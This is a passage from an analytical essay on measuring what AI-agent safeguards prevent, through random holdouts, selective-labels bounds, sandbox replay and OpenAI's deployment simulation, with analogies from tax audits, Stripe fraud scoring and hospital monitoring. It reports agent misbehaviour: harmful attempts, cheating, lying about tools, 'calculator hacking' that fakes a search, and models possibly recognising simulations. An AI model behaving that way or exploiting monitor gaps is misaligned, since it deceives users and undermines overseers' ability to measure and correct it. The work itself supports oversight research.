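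| Method | Money recovered | Bias in the estimated average underpayment | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with some random picks | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

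The first three methods recovered similar amounts, within the margin of error, so nearly eliminating bias cost little or no revenue. But it made the estimates less precise. Counting both bias and random error, a typical estimate from adaptive bin sampling is off by about 31%, compared with about 10% for the greedy method with some random picks. The biased method is therefore better for a single rough estimate. Henderson and colleagues prefer the unbiased one because public agencies often need a guarantee, and nobody can know the size of the bias without complete data on the true values, which this experiment happened to have. Their method can also be made more precise by giving up some revenue. One setting recovered $1 million less over the nine years and reduced the standard deviation from 31% to 24.5%.

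Auditing tax returns is more like reading an AI system's outputs than blocking them. An audit recovers money and shows whether the return was accurate, so even a greedy auditor keeps learning about the returns that look worst. In the experiment, the greedy auditor's mistaken predictions also led it to audit many ordinary returns. An overseer who blocks every suspicious output learns least about those outputs.

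### Data for the next controller

The company doesn't need a probe if it only wants to improve its existing safeguard. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996) prove in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance* that, under certain conditions, the best data for designing a controller come from a plant that is already under control. For two common design goals, the ideal controller to run while collecting the data is the one the engineer is trying to find.

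The plant with c = 0.9 and h = 1 gives some idea why. Under the controller u = −0.9y, the carry-over is c − 0.9h, which is zero, so the output contains only fresh noise. An engineer who sees this knows that the controller is right. A plant with c = 1.8 and h = 2 would produce the same record, but the same controller would be right for it too, so not knowing which plant it is matters only to someone who wants to switch the controller off.

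Hjalmarsson and colleagues simulated a somewhat more complicated plant, with 1,000 readings per experiment, and measured how far each resulting controller's performance fell short of the ideal. The shortfall was 14 times larger with open-loop data than with data from the ideal closed loop, and 74 times larger when the test signal was weaker. Part of the gap arose because feedback made the input vary much more. With equally variable inputs, the closed-loop data still gave an improvement of more than 50%.

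Nobody has the ideal controller in advance, so the paper also tests a practical version that begins in open loop, designs a first controller, and collects the remaining data with it running. For most splits of the 1,000 readings between the two stages, this did almost as well as the ideal. But when the open-loop stage was too short, the first controller was sometimes poor enough to make the plant unstable.

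The proof assumes that the engineer's family of models includes the true plant, so that noise is the only source of error. No one has such a family for AI agents. Even so, the log collected under the present gate seems a good basis for adjusting that gate slightly, for example to reduce false alarms near the threshold.

### Allowing harm in order to learn

The full 300-session probe has a 63% chance of causing at least one harm, and if the true rate is 2%, the company should expect six harms. Many people would object that it is wrong to knowingly allow harm in order to gain information. The expected gain of $4,000 doesn't resolve this objection, because adding up the dollars assumes that savings for some people make up for losses to others. The savings go to the company and its users, while the harm may fall on someone who never agreed to take part, such as the owner of a file that the agent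 exposes.

The objection is most convincing when a monitor has flagged a particular act and an overseer lets it run anyway, perhaps knowing whom it will hurt. It is weaker when the company randomly picks which sessions to leave uncorrected before any of them begin. The overseer then knows only that some session may go wrong, as does any company that relies on a monitor with a 20% miss rate.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they withhold a treatment from some patients. The widely used principle of equipoise allows them to assign treatments at random as long as there is genuine uncertainty about which is better. At the start of the probe, the company is close to equipoise, since the two options differ by five cents per session. But a harm in the first session would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 95%, and the company would then be continuing the probe mainly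 for the information.

A strict reading of equipoise might therefore require the company to stop at the first harm. That would lower the expected number of harms from 1.14 to 0.63. It would also lower the expected gain from $4,207 to about $3,310, mostly because a single unlucky harm would lead the company to reject the safer model in 26% of cases. A company that takes the objection seriously could reasonably accept the smaller gain.

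Never probing can harm people too. If the model is the safer one, its users needlessly lose $9,000 worth of work over 10,000 sessions. Not knowing the uncorrected rate can also be dangerous, because the company can't tell what to expect if the safeguard fails. If its staff get used to seeing few harms and loosen the safeguard anyway, they are running a probe with no time limit and perhaps nobody counting the harms.

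Tax authorities have accepted a milder version of this trade-off when they audit at random. More than half of the random audits in the experiment by Henderson and colleagues found almost nothing, so they mostly burdened people who had done nothing wrong, and critics have objected to random audits for that reason. Withholding a correction needs a much better justification, because it could lead to a stranger losing their data, while an unnecessary audit takes up an honest taxpayer's time and causes them worry.

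A short probe with a stopping rule seems defensible if the company can undo any harm, the harm is limited to its own systems, and the staff who use those systems know about the probe. If the harm would be irreversible, or would affect outsiders who haven't consented, the objection should prevail, and the company has to rely on blocked requests and simulations even if they give a less certain answer. Until it has that answer, the company should plan for the 2% rate whenever it considers removing the safeguard or letting someone else use the model without it.

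## How can correction be withheld at random to reveal what it prevented?

When a system blocks an agent's attempt, nobody finds out whether the attempt would have done harm. Reviewers can read the blocked command, but the text doesn't always show whether it would have failed. Court records have the same gap, because when a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that defendant would have turned up for court if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies data of this kind, in which the decisions being evaluated also determine which outcomes anyone observes.

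### What the log can say without an experiment

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that made very small loans. If an algorithm rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had accepted, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no such record for applicants the officer had rejected and the algorithm accepted, because they never received a loan.

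Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, uses only cases with recorded outcomes. It relies on judges who differ in leniency but handle similar cases. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants. An algorithm can pick out the riskiest of those released until only 80% of the original group would go free, and researchers can compare the remainder with the defendants freed by a judge who releases 80%. They know how everyone in both groups behaved because all of them were released. But contraction can't estimate outcomes for release rates above 90%, and an uncorrected rate is the outcome when 100% are released.

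For the cases that nobody observed, the log alone gives only a range. The share of sessions that would end in harm without correction is

observed harm + (share of sessions blocked) × λ

where λ is the share of blocked sessions that would have ended in harm. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, start from the same position. If nothing is known about how cases came to be observed, λ can be anything from 0 to 1.

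In the running example, the system blocks 2,780 of 100,000 sessions and misses 200 attempts. If all 200 missed attempts do harm, the rate of harm without correction is between 0.2%, if none of the blocked sessions would have done harm, and 2.98%, if all of them would have. The gap equals the share of sessions blocked. If reviewers read the blocked acts and correctly dismiss the 1,980 false alarms, the upper bound falls to 1%.

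A second decision-maker can narrow the range further. Suppose software randomly assigns agents' requests for permission to two human reviewers. The first approves 90% of requests, and 4% of all the requests she receives end in harm. If she had approved everything, the figure would be between 4% and 14%. The second approves 80%, and 5% of all the requests he receives end in harm, which gives a range of 5% to 25%. Since both receive the same mix of requests, the rate of harm if every request were approved must lie between 5% and 14%. D'Amour explains a general version of this result, due to Ben-Michael and colleagues, and notes that it gives tighter bounds than using only the most permissive decision-maker.

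Getting a single number requires a stronger assumption, such as that observed and unobserved cases with the same recorded features would have turned out alike. Together with strict overlap, this gives one answer through inverse probability weighting. In the running example, it would mean that all 800 blocked attempts would have done harm, because all 200 missed ones did. That may well be wrong, since a monitor might mostly catch clumsy attempts, which are also the most likely to fail by themselves. A fixed threshold also violates overlap, because no high-scoring acts go unblocked.

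Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, compromise by assuming a limit on how far the unobserved cases differ from the observed ones. If the company is confident that at least 60% of blocked attempts would have succeeded, between 480 and 800 of them would have done harm, and the uncorrected rate is between 0.68% and 1%. The company can justify such a limit with a proxy outcome, as a bank that refused a loan can check whether the applicant defaulted on other credit.

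They also recommend calculating how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion, which they call the breakdown level. In data from an Australian bank, a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and they calculated how much hidden difference between funded and unfunded applicants would erase that gap. Suppose our company would relax its safeguard only if the uncorrected rate were below 0.5%. The rate would be that low only if fewer than 300 of the 800 blocked attempts (37.5%) would have succeeded had they not been blocked, even though every missed attempt succeeded. A manager can at least debate whether such a large difference is plausible.

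*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) tries five ways of filling in the missing outcomes for detained defendants and notes that all such methods depend on assumptions nobody can verify. Arguments over which method to use may therefore never end. Withholding some corrections at random replaces the assumption with a known probability of withholding.

### The holdout estimator

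In a holdout, software draws a random number for each flagged act and lets the act proceed if the number falls below a set probability p. It then records whether harm followed. To estimate how much harm all the flagged acts would have done, the company adds up the harms it observed, each divided by its probability of being left alone:

T = Σ hᵢ / pᵢ

Here hᵢ is 1 if act i does harm and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over the acts that proceeded. A harmful act with a 5% chance of proceeding adds 20 to the total one time in 20 and nothing otherwise, so on average it counts once. This works without assumptions about the monitor or the model's motives, as long as the draws are random and independent and letting one act proceed doesn't affect the outcome of another.

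The variance of T is

Σ hᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ

over all flagged acts, including those whose outcomes nobody saw. The company can estimate it from the acts that proceeded, as Σ hᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ².

Suppose the company lets 5% of its 2,780 flagged acts proceed, or 139 acts. About 40 of these are real attempts and 99 are false alarms. If 30 of the attempts cause harm, the estimate for all flagged acts is 30 × 20 = 600. Its variance is 30 × 0.95 / 0.0025 = 11,400, so the standard error is about 107.

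Blocking every flagged act would prevent 600 harms. The other 200 attempts would fail anyway, so counting every block as a prevented harm would overstate the benefit by a third. During the trial, blocking prevented about 570 harms, because 30 went ahead.

If the 200 unflagged attempts also did harm, the uncorrected total is 800 harms from 1,000 attempts, a rate of 0.8%. The figure for unflagged attempts has to come from a random audit. With the simple audit described earlier, which had a standard error of 61, the standard error of the total rises from 107 to about 123.

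A larger holdout gives a better estimate, but at a steep price.

| Share of flagged acts left alone | Harms allowed, on average | Standard error of the estimate of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 244 |
| 5% | 30 | 107 |
| 10% | 60 | 73 |
| 25% | 150 | 42 |

For small holdouts, halving the error requires allowing about four times as much harm, so it is much better to use information that can be gathered without allowing any harm. If reviewers have read every flag and know that 800 were real attempts, the company can take the success rate among the released attempts (30 of 40, or 75%) and apply it to all 800. The estimate is still 600, but the standard error falls to about 53 because the company no longer has to estimate the number of attempts. Getting the same precision from the plain sum would require a holdout of more than 15% and allow over 90 harms.

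Holdouts also work for corrections that don't hide the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes selective labels from intervention effects, where a decision changes the outcome that people later record. A written warning to an agent falls under intervention effects, since the session continues and everyone can see how it ends. The company then has to compare the weighted total for sessions with the warning to the weighted total for sessions without it.

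### How Stripe let some suspected fraud through

Payment companies have used holdouts for years. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes one at Stripe, which processes online payments and uses a model to score each for fraud. When engineers retrained the model a year after launch with the same method, it performed much worse on the new validation data. The first model had been blocking payments, so the new data no longer represented what would have happened without it. Manapat says that this caused the dramatic fall, although fraudsters do also adapt.

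Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures. Of a million payments, 900,000 score below the blocking threshold, and 10,000 of those are fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above it. Stripe lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent. Multiplying the 4,000 by 20 gives 80,000 frauds above the threshold, or 89% of the estimated total of 90,000. As in the agent example, the 80,000 includes the 4,000 that went through.

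The log records each payment's score, its chance of going through, what the model would have done and what the system did. Engineers can use those records to evaluate any new model or threshold, including a looser one, as long as every payment had some chance of going through. They can't do this with a log from a fixed gate, because the payments it blocked had no chance of going through.

Stripe later made the chance of letting a payment through depend on its fraud score, releasing many payments just above the blocking threshold and perhaps one in 10,000 of those with the highest scores. Manapat compares this to a risk team granting $10,000 a month to spend on deliberately allowing fraud. The money is better spent on payments the model is unsure about than on those that are almost certainly fraudulent.

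A short calculation supports him, with a condition. Divide the flagged acts into groups with similar scores. Let q be the share of a group that would do harm and c the cost of each harm, and suppose the company multiplies each group's observed share by the group's size. For a fixed total cost, the variance is smallest when p is proportional to

√((1 − q) / c)

Acts that would do harm 98% of the time should then go ahead one-fifth as often as acts that would do harm half the time. Acts whose harm costs 100 times as much should go ahead one-tenth as often. But if the company uses the plain sum T, the factor 1 − q drops out, and a uniform holdout is best for harms of equal cost. Lowering p for high scores then reduces harm but loses more precision than it should. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which estimates the worst losses from incomplete outcomes, similarly ranks outcomes to reveal by how much uncertainty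 each removes per unit of cost.

Very small probabilities make the estimates unstable. Stripe tracked its model's performance over a rolling 90-day window. A payment that had a one-in-10,000 chance of going through counted as 10,000 payments, so the estimate jumped when that payment entered the window and again when it left.

### Six ways to monitor a hospital's predictor

A company may want an alarm when behavior changes rather than an estimate of a total, and randomizing may or may not help raise one. Feng and colleagues compared six ways of raising such an alarm for their model, which predicts unplanned returns to hospital. After each prediction, clinicians either book a follow-up appointment or don't.

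Comparing predictions with what happened to the patients who received each option gives biased results if clinicians follow the predictor. Each option then goes mainly to patients who do well under it, so a smaller share of them return than if everyone received that option. This makes the predictor look worse for patients predicted to return and better for those predicted not to. An alarm based on these figures may sound for no reason or fail to sound when it should.

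Each of the six procedures pairs one of three criteria with one of two kinds of data. The criteria are the average accuracy of the predictions, their accuracy within chosen groups of patients, and whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group. The data come from treatment that is either chosen by clinicians or randomized. All six procedures use a CUSUM chart, which adds up how far results fall short of expectations, starting from whichever past moment makes the total largest. An alarm sounds when the total passes a limit.

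In the simulations, one patient arrived at each step, and the risk of returning suddenly rose at step 500. Feng and colleagues tested 12 settings, varying the size of the rise (10% or 20%), the option it affected, and whether it applied to all patients, a known group, or a group that the procedure hadn't defined correctly. They set each limit to give a 10% chance of any false alarm over 4,000 steps. When treatment was randomized, patients were still more likely to get the option the predictor recommended, but by a smaller margin than when clinicians chose.

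The unadjusted method was the fastest to detect the change when it affected everyone, partly because deploying the predictor had already lowered the predictor's apparent accuracy before anything went wrong. In other settings, the unadjusted method was among the slowest. Of the adjusted methods, those that checked for overly extreme predictions were consistently best at detecting the change.

Clinicians left most patients without a follow-up appointment, so randomizing increased the number who had one. This sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments and slowed it when the change affected patients without them. Randomizing helped the first two criteria more than the third because those two use inverse weights, which randomizing made less extreme. The third criterion performed about equally well with randomized and ordinary data, and Feng and colleagues considered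 using it with ordinary data a reasonable choice for this hospital.

For agents, leaving a flagged act alone is the rare option, so a holdout should help most in detecting changes in what flagged acts would do if left alone. It would slightly slow the detection of changes among corrected acts. The third criterion can show that the monitor's scores have become wrong, but it doesn't estimate how much harm correction prevents, so it would be less useful to a company that needs that rate. With ordinary data, it also requires the log to contain everything that influenced both the correction and the outcome.

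Ordinary data are also difficult to use because people's habits of correction change. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) uses TREWS, a hospital system that predicts septic shock, as its motivating example. Other researchers had found that TREWS alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics more often and sooner. A clinician's response to an alert also depended on earlier experience with the system, so the chance of treatment was likely to keep changing as trust grew or faded. Weights calculated from earlier treatment decisions could therefore become inaccurate.

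A simple accuracy figure for patients who received no extra treatment doesn't apply to everyone, because they are mostly the ones with low predicted risk. But nothing altered their outcomes, and Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show how to use such records to detect a change. Suppose that, among agent sessions with a given score, the uncorrected ones always have a harm rate one percentage point lower than the whole group would have without correction. If the rate in the uncorrected sessions rises from 2% to 3%, the whole group's rate without correction has also risen by one point, even though nobody can tell either group's true rate from the log alone. This method stops working as soon as reviewers change how they choose which sessions to correct. A holdout avoids the problem because the company itself sets the chance that a session goes uncorrected.

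### What to randomize, and for how long

Releasing individual flagged acts is only one possible design. The alternatives measure different things and put different people at risk.

| Design | What it measures | Main risk or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running before launch | Harm in all sessions before correction exists | All of the harm happens, and later models may behave differently |
| Randomly delayed response | Harm done during the delay | Some damage may be permanent by the time anyone responds |
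| Randomized threshold | Harm from acts that score between the thresholds | Nothing is learned about the highest scores |
| Randomizing whole teams | Harm including what agents learn from teammates | Harm may spread within a team, and there are fewer independent units |
| Randomizing time periods | Harm when correction is off for everyone | Agents may notice, and effects may last into the next period |

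In silent running, a new monitor records flags before anyone acts on them. In the running example, this would reveal all 800 harms per 100,000 sessions, with no weighting or missing outcomes. This adds no harm if the safeguard isn't ready, but delaying a finished safeguard to collect data is a 100% holdout. If a company can't launch everywhere at once, it can choose at random which teams get the safeguard first. Comparing the early and late teams during the same weeks avoids mistaking a change in traffic for an effect of the safeguard.

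Delaying the response suits harm that is gradual and reversible. On systems it can restore from a backup, the company might randomly assign some flags to an immediate response and others to a response after ten minutes. It would learn how much damage ten more minutes allow, which is useful if it is deciding whether to hire more reviewers. But an agent that needs an hour to complete a harm would look harmless in this trial, so the result doesn't show how often harm would occur without any correction.

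Randomizing the threshold withholds correction only from borderline acts. Suppose the company uses its present threshold in half of the 100,000 sessions and a looser one in the other half, and 600 of the usual 2,780 flags score between the two. About 300 borderline acts then go ahead in the looser half. If 30 of them do harm, that half has 130 harms, compared with 100 in the other half. Because the threshold is chosen at random, the company can use it as an instrument and divide the difference in harms by the difference in blocked acts. The result, 30/300, is an estimate that 10% of borderline acts do harm when they aren't blocked.

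That comparison is noisy, with a standard error of about five percentage points, because it includes the 100 missed harms in each half. The 300 borderline acts alone give the same 10% with a standard error of 1.7 points, but the noisier comparison has the advantage of including everything that happened later in the session, such as retries after a refusal. Both estimates apply only to borderline acts. The other 2,180 flags scored higher, and their rate of harm may be very different.

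Randomly assigning cases to human reviewers can provide a similar instrument without deliberately withholding correction, if some reviewers are more lenient than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the assignment of cases to decision-makers as such an instrument. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) applies the idea to bail judges in New York City. It considers a policy of releasing everyone and a milder one under which the strictest 90% of judges match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. Predicting the results of the milder policy relies much less on anything outside the data. A company could likewise ask what would happen if all its reviewers were as lenient as the most lenient tenth.

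When one correction affects the next act, the company should randomize a larger unit than the single act. Someone with a stolen card may try it ten times in a row, so Manapat recommends allowing or blocking a whole payment session instead of each attempt. The same approach suits agents that retry after a refusal. If agents read one another's work, the company should randomize whole teams, because Vaid found that even a rejected attempt to cheat could influence teammates.

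Randomizing larger units, such as teams, gives less independent information per session. If each team accounts for 20 sessions and the outcomes of any two sessions in a team have a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many sessions as one that randomizes each session separately. Treating the sessions as independent would make the standard error too small, so one team's bad habit could look like strong evidence about all teams.

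If all agents share a single record, no two teams are separate, so the company can only randomize by time, for example by switching correction off on randomly chosen days. The strength of the evidence then depends more on the number of days than on the number of sessions. With four days, two of them uncorrected, there are only six possible schedules, so the uncorrected days would be the two worst one time in six by chance alone. With ten days, five of them uncorrected, there are 252 schedules, so the uncorrected days would be the five worst by chance only one time in 252, and that result would be strong evidence that correction had an effect. The company should also discard the first hours of each day if agents are still using what they wrote the day before.

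### When some acts must never go ahead

No responsible company would give every kind of flagged act even a small chance of going ahead. An act with no chance of going ahead can't add anything to T, so the sum counts it as harmless, and the result doesn't show that anything is missing.

Suppose 100 of the 800 blocked attempts would have deleted a customer's only copy of some data. The company always blocks these and lets 5% of the other flagged acts proceed. If 27 of the acts it lets proceed do harm, the estimate is 540 harms, with a standard error of about 101. The 100 excluded attempts would have added between 0 and 100 more, so the total number of harms is still fairly well known. But if an ordinary harm costs $100 and a deletion costs $50,000, the ordinary harms cost about $54,000 and the deletions could have cost up to $5 million, so the experiment has measured about 1% of the possible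 cost.

The company should therefore report the two kinds separately and state which acts its estimate covers. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues likewise specify that their method detects changes only among patients who had some chance of receiving no extra treatment.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give a legal example of such an exclusion. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so court records can't show how they would have behaved if released. An algorithm trained on released defendants can only make predictions for them by extrapolating. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest assuming that experts are right wherever they nearly always make the same decision, and filling in the missing outcomes accordingly.

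One test of this used calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. In a partly artificial version of the data, a model trained only on investigated cases did badly on the cases that staff confidently dismissed. The failure showed up only after the missing outcomes were filled in and the model was tested on those cases too.

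For the deletions, the equivalent assumption is that all 100 would have succeeded. That is a sensible basis for deciding how many backups to keep, but it isn't a measurement. Citing it as evidence that the monitor prevented 100 disasters would be circular, because the only reason to believe it is the monitor's own decisions.

### Checking the results every day

A company that allows harm in order to learn will want to check the results constantly and stop as soon as it can. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals aren't reliable when used this way, because their 5% chance of missing the true rate applies only to a single look at a time fixed in advance. With ten equally spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%, and with 100 looks it is about 37%. Someone who keeps looking will eventually find an interval that excludes the true rate, and may stop the trial at that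 moment.

The limits that Feng and colleagues used deal with this for a fixed number of patients. They mention methods that don't require a fixed number as future work. These methods produce intervals that remain valid however often people check the data and whenever they stop.

One way to construct them is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a proposed harm rate q at odds that would be fair if q were correct. After n released acts, k of them harmful, a gambler who spreads the bets evenly over all possible rates has

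W(q) = ∫₀¹ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dx / (qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ)

dollars. If q is the true rate, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, even if the game goes on forever. The 95% interval consists of every q against which the gambler still has less than $20.

With 30 harms among 139 released acts, the observed rate is 21.6%. An ordinary interval runs from about 16% to 29%, while this one runs from about 12% to 34% because it has to stay valid whenever the results are checked.

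In return, the company may be able to stop releasing acts much sooner. Suppose blocking is worthwhile if more than 5% of flagged acts would do harm. If seven of the first 32 released acts do harm, the gambler who bet against 5% has about $42. The company can then stop the releases and go back to blocking every flagged act, having allowed seven harms instead of 30. But the interval runs from 5.7% to 48%, so the company has enough evidence to keep blocking but little idea of the total. It should also report the interval and not just the observed 22%, which early stopping biases upward, as in the 300-session probe.

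These guarantees assume that the harm rate stays the same during the trial, so a new model or a patched prompt means starting again with $1. Harm may also be discovered too late for a rule to stop the trial early. Manapat explains that cardholders may take weeks or months to dispute a fraudulent payment, so Stripe waited 60 days for disputes before using the data. If an agent's mistakes took as long to come to light, a company that released 139 acts in a month would finish the trial before it knew about most of the harm.

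## Can replaying real work in a sandbox replace live experiments?

In a live holdout, a company learns what correction prevents by letting some of the harm happen. Replaying an AI agent's work may be safer. The company can return a copy of the agent to the moment before a correction and let it continue in a sandbox with the correction off, which isn't possible with a factory or a patient. OpenAI and the AI Security Institute both restarted recorded runs to study misbehavior they had already seen. If a company did the same with a random sample of corrected sessions, it could estimate how they would have ended without correction, provided the copies behave as the originals would have.

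### Running on from the point of correction

The procedure has five steps.

1. Just before a correction takes effect, save everything that the agent's next steps depend on: the conversation so far, its files and running programs, and the versions of the model and its instructions.
2. Restore this state in a sandbox, with copies or simulations of the outside systems that the agent was using.
3. Let the restored agent continue with the correction still on, and check that it does what the original did.
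4. Restore the state again and continue with the correction off, so that the blocked command runs or the warning never arrives. Repeat both versions several times.
5. Grade how every run ends. The difference between the two shares that end in harm estimates what the correction prevented.

The protocol in *ReplayRCA* (2026) runs five continuations with a changed action and five with the agent's original action. Both sets go through the same restart, in case restarting alone affects how a run ends. The repeats are necessary because changing one step leads to a range of outcomes, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains.

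In the running example, the company could replay all 800 blocked attempts. If 600 of them do harm in the sandbox, the standard error is at most about 12, compared with 53 for the best estimate from a 5% live holdout, which also let 30 harms happen. But that standard error doesn't account for mistakes in the sandbox. If a simulated mail server wrongly rejects some messages, and a tenth of the harmful attempts fail as a result, the estimate will be about 540 instead of 600, and more replays won't correct it.

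A copy can also seem exact when it isn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies behaved identically, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the original run's position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched. A company should therefore compare its copies with the original run, not just with one another. The mismatches never changed the final grade in this experiment, which used a fixed script in place of a language model, so their effect on an estimated rate of harm is unknown.

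*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of replay on simulated robot arms, running 128,340 continuations from saved points. In one set of 66 failed runs, 14 contained a point from which the robot had at least an even chance of success if left alone. That number rose to 34 when a scripted recovery move was also available. In some other sets, the recovery move made success less likely.

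They also calculated when it is worth stopping the robot and starting again. Even a monitor that caught every failure could interrupt only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before the losses from needless restarts outweighed the savings from early stops. One real monitor, tuned for a false alarm rate of 5%, did worse than never intervening.

By 2020, Waymo had applied the same idea to the safety drivers in its self-driving cars. The drivers took over when they saw trouble, so the crash record reflected the car and the driver together. Waymo therefore simulated what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, and lists 18 actual collisions and minor contacts and 29 simulated ones. The actual record alone would have missed about 62% of the total. The simulations are less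 reliable than real events because they have to predict how other people on the road would have reacted. Waymo's later safety studies avoid this problem by counting real crashes of cars without a driver, but a company can do that only once it is willing to remove the driver.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Before releasing a new model, a developer has no record of it in use, but does have conversations with the previous model. In deployment simulation, the new model answers those recorded conversations, and the developer measures how often it misbehaves. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026).

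Their procedure also has five steps. They choose user messages at random from recent conversations and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, a portion they call the prefix. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior. Language-model graders then mark the replies that show each known kind, and the share marked is the forecast for that kind. After release, they check the forecasts by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

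The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of behavior, from hateful content to lying about tools. The baseline was OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts chosen because they had previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

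That comparison slightly exaggerates the simulation's advantage. In three of the 13 cases, all involving extremist content, neither model failed any of the challenging prompts, so the baseline predicted no change, which counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the baseline seven. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the baseline in 16.

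OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, and that the method can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Most of these predictions were retrospective. The researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes only for GPT-5.4. They filed the first forecasts before the model's release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones after release, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table shows five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

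| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast put the rate too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall, but the rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

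Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They came closer in 11 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A planned comparison with the challenging prompts favored the simulation (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected a mistake in that baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they don't call the result confirmatory.

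Last period's rate is already a good prediction when little has changed. Among the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer to the actual rate than last period's rate did in 8 of 11. But a developer can't know before release which categories will change that much, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best.

The audit for new misbehavior has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. This result is encouraging, but the behavior was fairly common and they ran the audit after the release.

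### Simulating the rest of the world

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. The model and the conversations matched real use, so any large difference in the rate of misbehavior had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared this result with GPT-5.4's answers to the older GPT-5.2 conversations, which isolated the effect of the conversation history.

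The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main problem was generating replies with different software from the live service, and they have since fixed this. Even old conversations can be useful. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and most of its predictions had the right order of magnitude. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents' work.

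Agents are harder to simulate because each action depends on the results of earlier ones. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the tools' responses for 120,000 recorded sessions of coding work by OpenAI staff. They gave this tool simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

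In a test of realism, a model saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the error rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, its rates of misbehavior were also close to those in the real sessions.

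I suspect this result is less reassuring for a replay with correction turned off. Williams and colleagues note that the original session helps the simulator less when the new run takes a different path. If a monitor blocked a command, the original session doesn't contain its output. The simulator then has to invent the output that determines whether the attempt does harm, and plausible output can still be wrong.

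*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a more cautious approach at the bank Nubank, which tests its customer-service agents with synthetic tool responses to catch faults early, such as failed tool calls. Its decisions about deployment still depend on how real customers fare.

### Does the model recognize the simulation?

Replay would be much less useful if models could tell it apart from real use. Williams and colleagues looked for three signs that GPT-5.2 could do this.

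| Sign | Real use | Simulated deployment | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
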